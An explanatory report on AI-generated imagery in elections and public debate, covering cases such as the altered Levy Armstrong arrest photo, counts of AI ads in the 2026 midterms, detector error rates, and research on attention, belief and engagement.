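# Synthetic Imagery in Elections and Public Debate: Effects on Attention, Belief and the Public Agenda

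## What synthetic imagery is and how a picture could move public opinion

Synthetic imagery means still pictures or video that a generative AI model has made or substantially altered. A user types a description, or uploads a photograph with an instruction, and the model returns a picture. Many of these models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture matching the description is left. The result can look like a photograph, a painting, a cartoon or film footage.

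Candidates, parties, governments and anonymous accounts now routinely publish such pictures. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that more than 200 AI-made commercials had been identified in the American midterm campaign by late October. But the number of pictures is a poor guide to their influence, because there are several steps between making a picture and changing public opinion, and a picture can fail at any of them.

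### Four kinds of picture

Photorealistic fakes, which pass for photographs of real events, cause the most alarm. On January 22, 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, over a protest against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that had disrupted a church service. The account of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of her under arrest with a neutral expression. The White House then posted the same photograph with her face altered so that she appeared to be weeping. Her husband filmed the arrest for more than seven minutes, and she never appears to cry in the video (Brook and Raza, 2026, *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*). The altered picture was highly realistic and had no watermark, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota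 Activist*.

A deepfake is a synthetic video, audio clip or still image that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The image of Levy Armstrong weeping is one example. The Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, posted another on February 23, 2026, a video in which the state's Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, promises with a sinister smile never to take anyone's guns. In *Republican Committee Published Fake AI Campaign Video*, Thompson (2026) traced the video to two still portraits from 2023 that an AI tool had animated.

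Cheapfakes are misleading footage that people make without AI, using ordinary software or none, by slowing a clip down, hiring a lookalike, or relabeling film of one event as another. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*. A clip from the G7 summit in Italy on June 13, 2024 seemed to show President Biden wandering away from the other leaders during a skydiving display. The footage was real, but it had been cropped to leave out the parachutists he was turning to speak to, who appear in a longer video (Poynter, 2024).

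Openly artificial pictures include memes, satire and campaign illustration. In April 2026, *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) described a largely AI-generated video in which Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, boxes Donald Trump while a narrator praises Gottheimer as a fighter. Viewers can tell without a fact check that the match never took place.

Campaigns also use generated pictures for routine purposes, to make a candidate look good or fill the space behind a slogan, where they might once have bought stock footage or hired a designer. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that by September 2026 many candidates were using AI to boost their own image and to show opponents unfavourably, though it remained unclear whether this would bring out voters.

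In practice these kinds overlap. Several of the year's best-known generated ads targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In one, from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, he seems to speak into the camera in front of a Texas flag. He never filmed it, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). His opponent, Ken Paxton, released another in which a synthetic Talarico delivers remarks the real one had made, with some wording changed and some context removed. Citizens for Sanity, a group, posted six more to mock him. One combines satire with photorealistic imagery. In a scene PolitiFact describes, a woman hurries three children past a lifelike Talarico and warns them not to make eye contact.

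Makers also have a motive to blur the categories. A White House official answered criticism of the Levy Armstrong picture by writing that the "memes will continue". In *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026), David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said that calling the picture a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke and so escape blame for manipulated media. The maker's label is therefore weak evidence of how a picture affects people. How real the picture looks to them and whether they know where it came from matter more.

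### From exposure to opinion

The altered arrest photograph can illustrate the steps. The first is exposure, which means the picture has to appear on someone's screen. The second is attention, which means that person has to look long enough to take it in, and perhaps pass it on. The third is belief. Researchers use the term "perceived credibility" for how true or authentic a viewer judges a picture, or the claim it accompanies, to be. Memory is also part of this step, since a viewer may forget the post and still recall weeks later that the woman cried.

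The picture might then change opinion, giving viewers a lower view of Levy Armstrong or of the White House. It might also make people consider immigration enforcement a more important issue, an effect scholars call agenda setting. Last, it might change how much people trust other pictures. A viewer who learns of the forgery may doubt the next arrest photograph, even if it is genuine. That doubt creates a liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fabricated.

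In the cases from 2026, a later step did not always depend on the one before it. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who broadly admires the White House's posts, told Huamani that people who spend much of their time online recognise such a picture at once as a meme, while their grandparents do not understand it and ask the family about it. He welcomes a fierce reaction because it helps the picture spread. If he is right, a picture can spread widely without being believed, and some people share it because they are angry that it is false.

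Fabricated videos of people defying ICE officers spread in January 2026. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, suggested that opponents of ICE could be watching them as "fan fiction". He also believes that most viewers cannot tell that they are fake. Both could be true of the same clip, so neither its view count nor its maker's intention shows what viewers believed. In May 2018 a Flemish socialist party posted a deepfake of Trump urging Belgium to leave environmental treaties. The party later said that it had meant only to provoke a conversation, but Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, notes that some commenters seem to have taken the video as real.

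A picture may also do damage when viewers disbelieve it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* that watching a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings behind, even when the viewer knows that the footage is synthetic. This is an expert's judgement that only experiments can test, but it is plausible, since people also come away from novels disliking the villain. In the same article, Nate Persily of Stanford says the main harm is that fakes give an excuse to anyone who wants to dismiss something real. That excuse can work on voters who have never seen a deepfake but have heard that they are everywhere.

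People can also believe a fake without changing their opinion. A voter who already despised Levy Armstrong could accept the weeping picture as genuine and think no differently afterward. Synthetic imagery can also turn opinion against its sponsor. Sarah Kreps of Cornell thought Paxton would have done better to present Talarico's quotations on their own, because the generated version risked tying Paxton to the public's dislike of AI. Each step therefore needs its own evidence. We can't infer from a fake reaching ten million screens that anyone believed it, or from an experiment in which most viewers believed a fake that any of them would vote differently.

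### Why photographs count as evidence

People worried about fakes long before AI because they have long treated photographs as evidence of what happened. A court will look at a photograph of a murder but has little use for a painting of one. *Transparent Pictures* (Walton, 1984) gave an influential account of the difference. A photograph depends on the scene, so if your ancestor had smiled for her photograph, the picture would have been different. A careful painting may depend on the scene too, but only through what the painter believed and chose to include. A camera also records things the photographer didn't notice, such as strangers in the background of a holiday photo.

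Walton also claimed that we literally see our dead relatives when we look at photographs of them. Cohen and Meskin reject that claim in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, but they agree that a photograph depends on how its subject looked. They compare a photograph to a thermometer, which carries information about a room because its reading would change if the temperature did. A photograph likewise carries information about how things looked, even for viewers who don't know where those things are now.

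Some portraits are as accurate as any photograph, yet viewers do not treat them as proof. Cohen and Meskin explain this by how viewers sort pictures. People recognize a photograph at a glance and believe that photographs in general reliably show how things look, but they see an accurate portrait as just another painting. A photograph's authority therefore depends partly on what viewers believe about photographs as a class, which matters a good deal for synthetic imagery. Cohen and Meskin conclude that photographs might not have had this authority if the history of picture-making had been different.

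Generation breaks the link between a picture and the scene it shows, so the White House picture fails Walton's test. If Levy Armstrong had laughed during her arrest, an editor with the same instruction could still have produced tears, because the tears came from the instruction. But viewers still classify generated pictures by how they look, and because this one looks like a photograph, they trust it as they would a photograph.

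In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) tested how often people mistake generated pictures for photographs. They showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors, half of them real and half generated. Participants correctly identified the generated pictures 63.7% of the time, but the figure was 29% for pictures from one model, FLUX.1-dev. That lower figure is based on only five pictures, and none of the 50 showed a politician. The researchers ran the survey in April 2025, and image models have improved since.

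Someone who answers "fake" to every image will catch every fake, so a detection rate alone doesn't measure discernment, the ability to tell genuine images from fabricated ones. It may instead reflect response bias, a general leaning towards one answer. Researchers can separate the two only by looking at answers on both fakes and real photographs.

Rini argues that recordings act as an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, that is, for what we accept on other people's word. Sometimes they correct a false account directly. For months in 1974 Richard Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up. Then a tape emerged on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. More often, Rini thinks, recordings work indirectly, because people speak more carefully when they know they may have been filmed. If anyone can fabricate a recording, both functions weaken,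 and viewers have to trust whoever supplied the footage, as they would with any other testimony.

Habgood-Coote, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that this overstates the change because trust in photographs always depended on people. He follows the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observed that digital editing made manipulation easy but brought no catastrophe, because newsrooms and forensic laboratories treat manipulation as misconduct and punish it. People were also breaking the rules long before deepfakes, with misleading cuts, false captions and altered speeds. On this view, deceptive deepfakes further reduce the reliability of an already imperfect practice.

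The Levy Armstrong case gives some support to each of them. Recordings did correct the false picture, as Rini's backstop should. The unaltered photograph was already public, and the husband's video followed a day later. But people believed those recordings partly because of where they came from, and the unaltered photograph came from the government's own side. Detection software was less help. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google's tool first identified the weeping image as manipulated with Google's AI and in a later test called it authentic. If Habgood-Coote is right that recordings are trustworthy mainly because of norms, then the quality of the forgery is less worrying than the fact that an official account published it and then defended it.

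### How to read an experiment

Högemann and colleagues gave everyone the same task, which suits a question about detection. Testing whether a picture changes opinions requires a comparison, and researchers usually make it with a randomised survey experiment. They recruit a few thousand people, and a computer randomly assigns each one to see the picture or to join a control group, which sees a neutral picture or none. Everyone then answers the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect.

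Random assignment makes the comparison fair. Outside an experiment, the people who saw a fake picture of Talarico probably follow politics more closely than those who did not, and may have disliked him already. When chance decides who sees the picture, the two groups start out nearly alike in a large sample. Any difference in their answers then comes from either the picture or chance.

Suppose that 2,000 voters take part, 1,000 in each group. In the control group, 500 (50%) say they would vote for the candidate, compared with 460 (46%) of those who saw the fake. Support is therefore 4 percentage points lower among those who saw it. Headlines sometimes use the larger figure of 8%, because 4 is 8% of 50. With groups of this size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of a few points. The usual 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, so the result is consistent with anything from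 a fall of 8.4 points to a rise of 0.4, and the researchers could not rule out that the fake had no effect. Four times as many participants would halve the margin.

Many studies ask for a rating instead of a vote, for example how warmly people feel towards the candidate from 0 to 100. Because scales differ between studies, researchers often convert the result into standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the same 2,000 people gave average ratings of 50 in the control group and 47 in the group that saw the fake, with a standard deviation of 25, the effect would be 3 divided by 25, or 0.12 standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone in the middle of the control group whose rating fell by 0.12 standard deviations would then rate the candidate higher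 than about 45% of that group does, down from 50%.

An average fall of 4 points in a candidate's support could mean that 40 people in every 1,000 stopped supporting him, or that 100 stopped while 60 others started. The average also covers only people to whom the researchers showed the picture. If only one voter in twenty sees the same fake during a campaign, and it has no effect on the rest, a fall of 4 points in the experiment becomes a fall of 0.2 points across the electorate.

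## How many generated pictures reach voters, and who makes them

Nobody has a complete count of the generated pictures in any election. Researchers' counts cover only part of the material, such as paid advertisements in the 2026 American midterms or pictures in election posts on X in 2024. Every count misses some generated pictures, and counts that rely on automatic detection also include some genuine ones. All these counts come closer to measuring what people make and post than what voters see.

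### Paid advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group that tracks American political advertising, published its first count of AI advertisements on May 28. It had found 33 ads that sponsors had made or enhanced with AI tools, 20 of which had first run since the start of April. Sponsors had spent at least $19.7 million on airtime and online placement for the 33 ads. By September 4 the group had found 164 ads, with total spending of just under $80 million. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by October 11 the group had found 220 ads in 34 states, with total spending of more than $137 million. For the whole 2024 campaign, the group had identified less than $50,000 of such spending.

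Republicans paid for most of the ads at every date. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the Republican share of the spending had reached 88% by October.

| Count published | Ads | Spending | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors | No AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 18% of ads | 52% of ads |
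| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 11% of ads, 14% of spending | 69% of ads, 78% of spending |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 12% of ads | 73% of ads |

After the election the spending figure rose to $187 million. That figure comes from a report by Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, summarised in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Deck adds that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That is hard to reconcile with the 81% in October, because sponsors would have had to release about 200 more ads in the last weeks, all of them Republican. The 90% may be a share of spending, or come from a different list of ads.

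Some of the growth reflects a wider search. In May the researchers relied mainly on news reports and on ads that carried an AI disclaimer, and their own coders had only just begun to watch for generated visuals. By September the coders were flagging suspected cases for the team to confirm. Because the May search favoured labelled ads, the unlabelled share was bound to rise once coders began to look at the pictures themselves. The number of labelled ads found still rose, from about 16 in May to about 59 in October.

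Still, most of these ads carried no label, and many did not have to. No federal law requires one, and Greenwood counted 30 states with some kind of disclaimer rule. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Franz and Ridout, two of the project's directors, blame this patchwork of rules for the missing labels.

The tally is almost certainly too low. A person confirms each suspected ad, which should keep false alarms rare, but the tally leaves out ads that nobody suspects. Franz said in May that his team catches obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. The team misses subtler uses, such as a generated handshake that replaces stock footage and looks like any other handshake.

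Even so, generated ads accounted for a small share of ad spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put total spending for the cycle at more than $7 billion by late October, so $137 million is about 2%. If anything, that share overstates the amount of generated footage on screen, because the tally counts an ad's whole budget even if only three seconds of it are generated.

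### Why so many came from Republicans

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that Republicans view the technology more favourably, and that their voters are more likely to approve of generated ads or feel neutral about them. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), the White House's digital team has also set an example for the party, and by April the party's Senate campaign committee had made more than half a dozen AI ads against Democrats. Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI daily.

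According to PolitiFact, a November 2025 study found that campaigns and other political actors had held back from generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. If Republicans feared this less, they would have started using it first.

But the search method may exaggerate the gap, because journalists write about a deepfake of an opponent and rarely about a generated skyline. If Democrats used AI mostly for backgrounds and filler, the tally would miss more of their ads. This is unlikely to account for a ratio of nearly seven to one, but nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from missed ads.

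### Election pictures on X in 2024

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied unpaid posts. They collected nearly 2.5 million images from posts that matched election keywords between July 1 and September 30, 2024, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, to classify each one as AI-generated or not. The model gave a usable answer for about 90% of the images and labelled 12.33% of those as AI-generated. A separate detector labelled only 1.37% of the posts' texts as AI-generated.

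A tenth of the image sharers posted 80% of the generated images. That seems to mean a tenth of all 379,000 accounts that posted any image. If so, about 38,000 accounts posted the 80%, which is more than two in five of the roughly 88,000 accounts that posted any generated image, so the posting was less concentrated than the 80% figure might suggest. The tenth can't refer to the 88,000 alone. They posted about 275,000 generated images, and if a tenth of them had posted 80% of those, the other 79,000 accounts would have posted only 55,000, fewer than one each. By comparison, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 0.1% of Twitter users shared about 80% of the fake news there during the 2016 election.

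The researchers ranked accounts by influence using the h-index, a measure that academics use for citations. An account scores 10 if it has posted at least 10 generated images that other users retweeted at least 10 times each. Of the 128 accounts in the top 1% of active accounts, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 showed no clear affiliation. This skew to the right does not simply reflect who uses X, since the top spreaders of AI text there split almost evenly, 77 to 74.

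Nearly 83% of the 128 leading spreaders paid for X Premium, which gives an account priority in replies and searches. They also scored higher than other accounts on a test for automation. Their scores clustered around two values, one typical of human users and one above the level that researchers treat as bot-like. So some of them were probably automated, though the test covered only 99 of the 128 and its scores are estimates.

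### How a detector's mistakes distort the count

A detector can miss a generated picture or flag a genuine one. Its sensitivity is the share of generated pictures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine pictures that it correctly leaves alone. The share it reports is therefore a mixture of correct hits and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

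Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 12% of pictures. The true share of generated pictures is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. Out of 1,000 pictures, about 93 are generated, and the detector flags about 75 of them. It also wrongly flags about 45 of the 907 genuine pictures, so more than a third of the 120 flagged pictures are genuine.

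When most pictures are genuine, specificity matters more than sensitivity, because wrongly flagging a small fraction of the genuine pictures can produce as many flags as all the generated ones do. With the same sensitivity, a specificity of 99% would put the true share of generated pictures at about 14%, and a specificity of 90% would put it at about 3%.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 2,400 images, half of them generated, and it scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed fakes and false alarms. But the genuine images came from a general web collection. Election posts contain campaign posters, retouched portraits and memes, which a model could more easily mistake for generated pictures.

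The headline figure of 12% for X could be about right or double the true share, depending on how the model's false positive rate is defined. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, quote a false positive rate of 6.5% and a false negative rate of 1.6% from a related paper by Chen's group, in which people checked 2,000 images by hand. If the model flags 6.5% of genuine pictures, the true share was about 6%. If 6.5% of the flagged pictures were genuine, the true share was nearly 12%.

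### Candidates' own posts

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for AI-generated images and text in what candidates themselves published. They listed 12,977 candidates who ran for American offices, from mayor to senator, between 2023 and 2025, and collected what they could find of their websites, emails and X posts. They checked the images with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the text with a commercial detector. These tools flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images and 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples as AI-generated. Nearly all the images came from the X accounts of 1,906 candidates, and the study left out video.

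The figure for images is very uncertain. The researchers tested their image model on 340 pictures from Chen's study, half of them labelled as generated. The model matched the labels in 78.3% of cases, missed generated pictures in 16.5% and wrongly flagged genuine ones in 5.2%. These percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all 340 pictures. The model therefore missed about 56 of the 170 generated pictures (a third) and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 genuine ones (over 10%).

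With those rates the formula gives a true share below zero, which is impossible. A detector that flags 10% of genuine pictures should flag at least 10% of a mostly genuine collection, but this one flagged 6.1%. Either it raised false alarms less often on the candidates' pictures than in the test, or some of the test labels were wrong. If it misses a third of generated pictures and never flags a genuine one, the true share is about 9%. If it also flags 5% of genuine pictures, the share falls to about 2%. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on AI use, but for images that is true only if false alarms are rare.

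Comparisons over time are safer, as long as the detector makes the same mistakes each year. The researchers gave each campaign a score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of its text and pictures that the detectors attributed to AI. Between 2024 and 2025 the average rose from 0.057 to 0.076 in races for state houses and from 0.055 to 0.089 for state senates, and more than doubled in races for the US House, from 0.062 to 0.135. But only 12 House candidates ran in 2025, all in special elections, and only two states held regular legislative elections that year, so some of the rise may reflect where the elections were held. The score also combines text and pictures, so it doesn't show how fast the use of AI pictures alone increased.

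Incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers. Candidates with more money scored very slightly higher, although one might expect poorer campaigns to use AI to save money. Republicans scored only about 5% higher than Democrats, a much smaller gap than in Wesleyan's tally. The two results are compatible because the tally covers video ads from 2026 and includes party committees and outside groups. Together they suggest that the Republican lead is mainly in advertising and is recent.

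Hardly anyone disclosed using AI. The researchers examined 505 X posts with flagged images and found no label from the candidate or the platform on any of them. Some of the images were presumably genuine and needed no label, but it is very unlikely that all were. Spending records were little more help in identifying AI use. Of 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, only four had paid for one that can make images or other graphical content.

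### Whether state laws made a difference

By the end of 2025, 26 states had laws on AI in elections. Texas and Minnesota prohibit deceptive AI content close to an election, and the others require a label. Gueorguieva and colleagues write in their abstract that candidates under such laws do not produce measurably less AI content, but they write in their introduction that candidates in federal races use modestly less.

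Both statements come from the same analysis, which compares candidates in a state before and after its law took effect and allows for changes that affected every state. For all offices together, the difference was −0.018 on a rescaled version of the AI score, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023, which is consistent with no effect. For federal candidates it was −0.035, with an interval from −0.064 to −0.005, so they did use somewhat less AI imagery. For state candidates it was −0.026, with an interval that includes zero. The state and federal estimates are close together, so the results do not show that the laws work better in federal races.

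The federal result also appears to depend on few people, because almost all the federal candidates ran in 2024 and a comparison within one state has to use the handful who ran in special elections. Another of the study's models, which is not limited to changes within a state, gives the opposite result, with candidates scoring about 6% higher under disclosure laws and 15% higher under prohibitions. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that the federal difference is not evidence that the laws changed behaviour.

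This analysis also could not show whether the laws reduce deceptive fakes, because most of the laws cover only deceptive content, while the score includes any AI-generated text or picture. A candidate could obey the law and still use many generated pictures that deceive no one.

### From pictures made to pictures seen

An ad's budget is only a rough guide to its audience, because the same money can buy different numbers of views. In the last 60 days before a general election, American broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rate for airtime, but they don't have to offer it to outside groups. *GOP's war for eyeballs* (Nichols and Kight, 2026) reported that in September Republicans were spending more than Democrats in North Carolina's Senate race but getting fewer ad views. By mid-October, Democrats were getting more for their money in several battlegrounds, according to *Republicans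 are flooding Senate races with ad money, but paying a premium* (Wright, 2026). They had also caught up in the number of Senate ads on broadcast television while still spending less, according to *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Republicans' 88% share of spending on generated ads may therefore have bought them less than 88% of the views.

Counts of posts are even less informative about audiences. Chen and colleagues gave every image equal weight, however many people saw it. For example, if 120 of 1,000 pictures were generated, and each got 100 views while each genuine picture got 1,000, generated pictures would make up 12% of the pictures but just over 1% of the views. If one generated picture instead got five million views, it would raise the generated share of views to 85%.

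A count of this kind would include the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong once, just as it would a meme from an account with no followers. Many people would also have seen the photograph in news stories reporting that it was false, but neither a count of posts nor a view counter on the original would record those views. Estimating exposure from any of these counts would require viewing figures for each picture, which depend heavily on whether people pay attention to generated pictures and share them.

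## Whether generated pictures win attention and get shared

A view count shows that a picture appeared on a screen, but the user may have scrolled past without looking at it. Researchers measure looking with eye-tracking cameras or dwell time, the number of seconds a post stays in view. They measure remembering by asking people afterwards what they saw, either from a list or in their own words. Vraga, Bode and colleagues (2019) compared both kinds of answer with eye-tracking records. Researchers measure action by counting likes, comments and shares, together known as engagement. Platforms count these automatically, so most large studies of generated pictures measure engagement and provide little evidence about looking or remembering.

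*Fleeting Attention While Scrolling* recorded more than 42,000 views of images in a simulated feed that resembled Instagram. Most posts got less than a second. Viewing time depended mainly on the viewer and much less on the post's content. A second is long enough to recognise a politician's face, but it leaves little time to notice signs that an image was generated, such as an extra finger.

### Looking without clicking

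Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, measured how much what people look at differs from what they act on. In one British and three American studies, participants spent two minutes with a copy of a social media feed containing 100 or 120 political posts, half from the left and half from the right. The feed cut each post off after about 100 characters, and participants had to click "Read more" to see the rest.

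People's politics barely affected which posts they opened. For someone one standard deviation further to the right, the odds of opening a right-wing post, relative to a left-wing one, were about 8% higher, while the relative odds of liking or sharing one were about 90% higher. These were text posts, and counting clicks misses people who take in a post at a glance, as they often do with pictures. But if pictures follow the same pattern, the likes on a fake video of James Talarico come mostly from Republicans, while many Democrats watch it without liking or sharing it.

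Other studies also find that looking and clicking differ. *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement* reports this difference from an online experiment and treats the two as separate stages, in which a person first stops at a post and then decides whether to respond. For *Why We Don't Click*, researchers tracked people's eyes for seven minutes as they browsed their own Facebook feeds, then asked them in interviews why they had deliberately not clicked on posts they had spent time viewing.

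### What makes a photograph spread

Pictures seem to help political posts get shared. In *Images that Matter*, Casas and Webb Williams (2019) collected about 150,000 tweets from one week in April 2015 about Black Lives Matter and one of its protests, ShutdownA14. Tweets with images got more retweets. They counted a retweet as a small act of participation because it keeps people talking about a movement and can bring in new supporters.

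The researchers thought images worked by provoking stronger emotions than text does. They predicted that enthusiasm, anger and fear would make people pass a message on, and that sadness would hold them back. They tested this with about 9,500 images that people had labelled by hand. The results supported the predictions for enthusiasm and fear, but not for anger. The study didn't assign pictures to messages at random, though, so activists may have attached their best photographs to messages that would have spread anyway.

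The basic result has held up in a larger study. Lu and Peng (2024), in *The Mobilizing Power of Visual Media Across Stages of Social-Mediated Protests*, analysed about ten million tweets from Black Lives Matter, Stop Asian Hate and the Women's March, and found that posts with images or video generally drew more engagement than text alone. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026) found that pictures containing people got the largest share of views, reposts and likes on Threads during Taiwan's Bluebird protests.

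A generator can produce a frightening or rousing scene on request, so generated pictures could have the same advantage. But they could lose some of it if viewers sense the scene never happened.

### Generated pictures against photographs

In *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 eye-tracking studies with 778 participants that compared AI-generated material with something else. People sometimes looked longer at the AI version and sometimes less. Where the studies allowed an interpretation, longer looks more often reflected difficulty or checking than enjoyment. For example, viewers of one film spent more time on AI-made subtitles than on professional ones and understood the film less well. In a study of paintings, people looked longer at the ones they believed a human had made, whether or not they were right.

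Few of these studies resemble scrolling through a feed. Osińska, Kortas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images vs. Real Photographs*, showed 36 adults 12 generated pictures and 12 photographs for ten seconds each and asked which were real. Participants got 70% right. Their fixations, the pauses in which the eye takes in detail, were slightly longer on the generated pictures, but most overall gaze measures did not differ. Participants were looking for fakes, and they had at least ten times as long to view each picture as most posts get in a feed.

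A fairer comparison keeps the post the same and changes only the picture. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or an AI image made to match it. Some versions credited the photograph or labelled the AI image. On average, demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and participants were poor at recalling where the picture had come from. Signing up for a newsletter differs greatly from sharing a campaign meme, but the result gives no sign that a picture attracts or repels readers just because it is AI-generated.

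### Memes on Instagram in 2024

In *The Meme Is the Message*, the main study of election pictures on Instagram, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 239,526 images from posts that mentioned the American election between April 5 and August 9, 2024. They used OpenAI's Provenance detector to label each image as AI-generated or not, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model to classify it as a meme or not. An image could be both AI-generated and a meme, such as a film poster that put Donald Trump into *Back to the Future*.

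They then used regression, a method that estimates how much each feature of a post contributes to an outcome while holding the other listed features constant. In simplified form, their model for likes was:

log(likes) = a + b₁ × followers + b₂ × meme + b₃ × AI + b₄ × (meme × AI) + error

"Meme" and "AI" equal 1 if the image has that label and 0 otherwise. The logarithm keeps a few very popular posts from dominating the result. A second model did the same for comments, and another pair of models also included the image's topic.

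Follower numbers predicted engagement best. The meme format (b₂) added between 0.25 and 0.35 standard deviations, which is fairly small by the usual convention. The coefficient for generation (b₃) was negative, so a generated picture that was not a meme got less engagement than an ordinary picture from an account of the same size. The interaction between meme format and generation (b₄) was positive. Chang and colleagues show the sizes of b₃ and b₄ only as points on a chart.

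The paper calls the interaction a "synergistic" boost, but a positive interaction does not mean that generated memes do better than ordinary ones. If b₂ is 0.30, b₃ is −0.20 and b₄ is 0.10, an ordinary meme scores 0.30 and a generated one scores 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10, or 0.20. The generated meme would do better only if b₄ were larger than the penalty in b₃. The paper says that traditional memes yielded greater engagement, which suggests that b₄ was not large enough. So the result supports turning a generated picture into a meme more clearly than it supports using AI to make a meme. The paper is also inconsistent about where the boost was greater, giving likes in its results and comments in its discussion.

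### How far to trust the Instagram result

Accounts that post memes differ from those that don't. A joke page with 100,000 followers will probably get more likes for a meme than a newspaper with the same number of followers gets for a photograph of a committee hearing. In the regression, that difference would appear as an effect of the format. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that popular accounts may use more AI. Among the 139 most prominent accounts, 8.4% of images were generated, compared with 5.2% overall.

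Comparing each account's posts with its own usual performance would remove much of this problem. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) did this for text on LinkedIn, comparing posts by 106,968 authors with each author's own average. The Instagram analysis did not make an equivalent comparison for pictures.

The automatic labels are another weak point. Two research assistants checked a random 500 images and found the labels right about 85% to 92% of the time. Only about 5% of the images were generated, so a detector that called every picture genuine would have been more accurate, at about 95%. A random 500 would also include only about 26 generated images, too few to estimate the detector's errors precisely.

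If the detector's mistakes were random, they would mix photographs into the AI group and make that group's disadvantage look smaller. If the detector tended to flag dull campaign graphics as AI, its mistakes would make the disadvantage look larger. Experts can also struggle to classify individual images. In an earlier version of the study, *Generative Memesis* (2024), the researchers said they could not tell whether a picture of Joe Biden's head on a cyborg was made with AI or Photoshop. The 2026 version presents the picture as a generative meme.

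The number of images is also unclear. The 2026 paper reports collecting 239,526 images, then narrowing them to 285,890 about the American election, which is impossible. The earlier version gives a starting total of 501,011, which makes 285,890 possible, but neither version explains how the researchers got from 501,011 to 239,526.

The collection ended in August because Meta, Instagram's owner, shut down CrowdTangle, the tool that supplied the posts. By then, Kamala Harris had been in the race for less than three weeks. The data therefore exclude the wave of generated cat pictures that accompanied false claims in September about immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, and anything better image models have made possible since.

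The study counted likes and comments but not shares, so it can't show whether people shared generated pictures. It also did not adjust for how many people saw each post. If Instagram's algorithm showed generated pictures to fewer people, those pictures would get fewer likes even if viewers enjoyed them just as much.

### What happened on other platforms

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected image posts from six days around the vote and ran a detector over them. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image. On X, the detector flagged 7.9% of the images, but those posts received 0.5% of the views, so a flagged image averaged about a seventeenth of the views of an unflagged one.

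Most of the accounts that posted many generated images had small followings, which partly explains the low figure. Realistic images that imitated news were less common but got more views than most other political types, including attacks on politicians and hateful images. Harmless satire and non-political pictures got slightly more views still.

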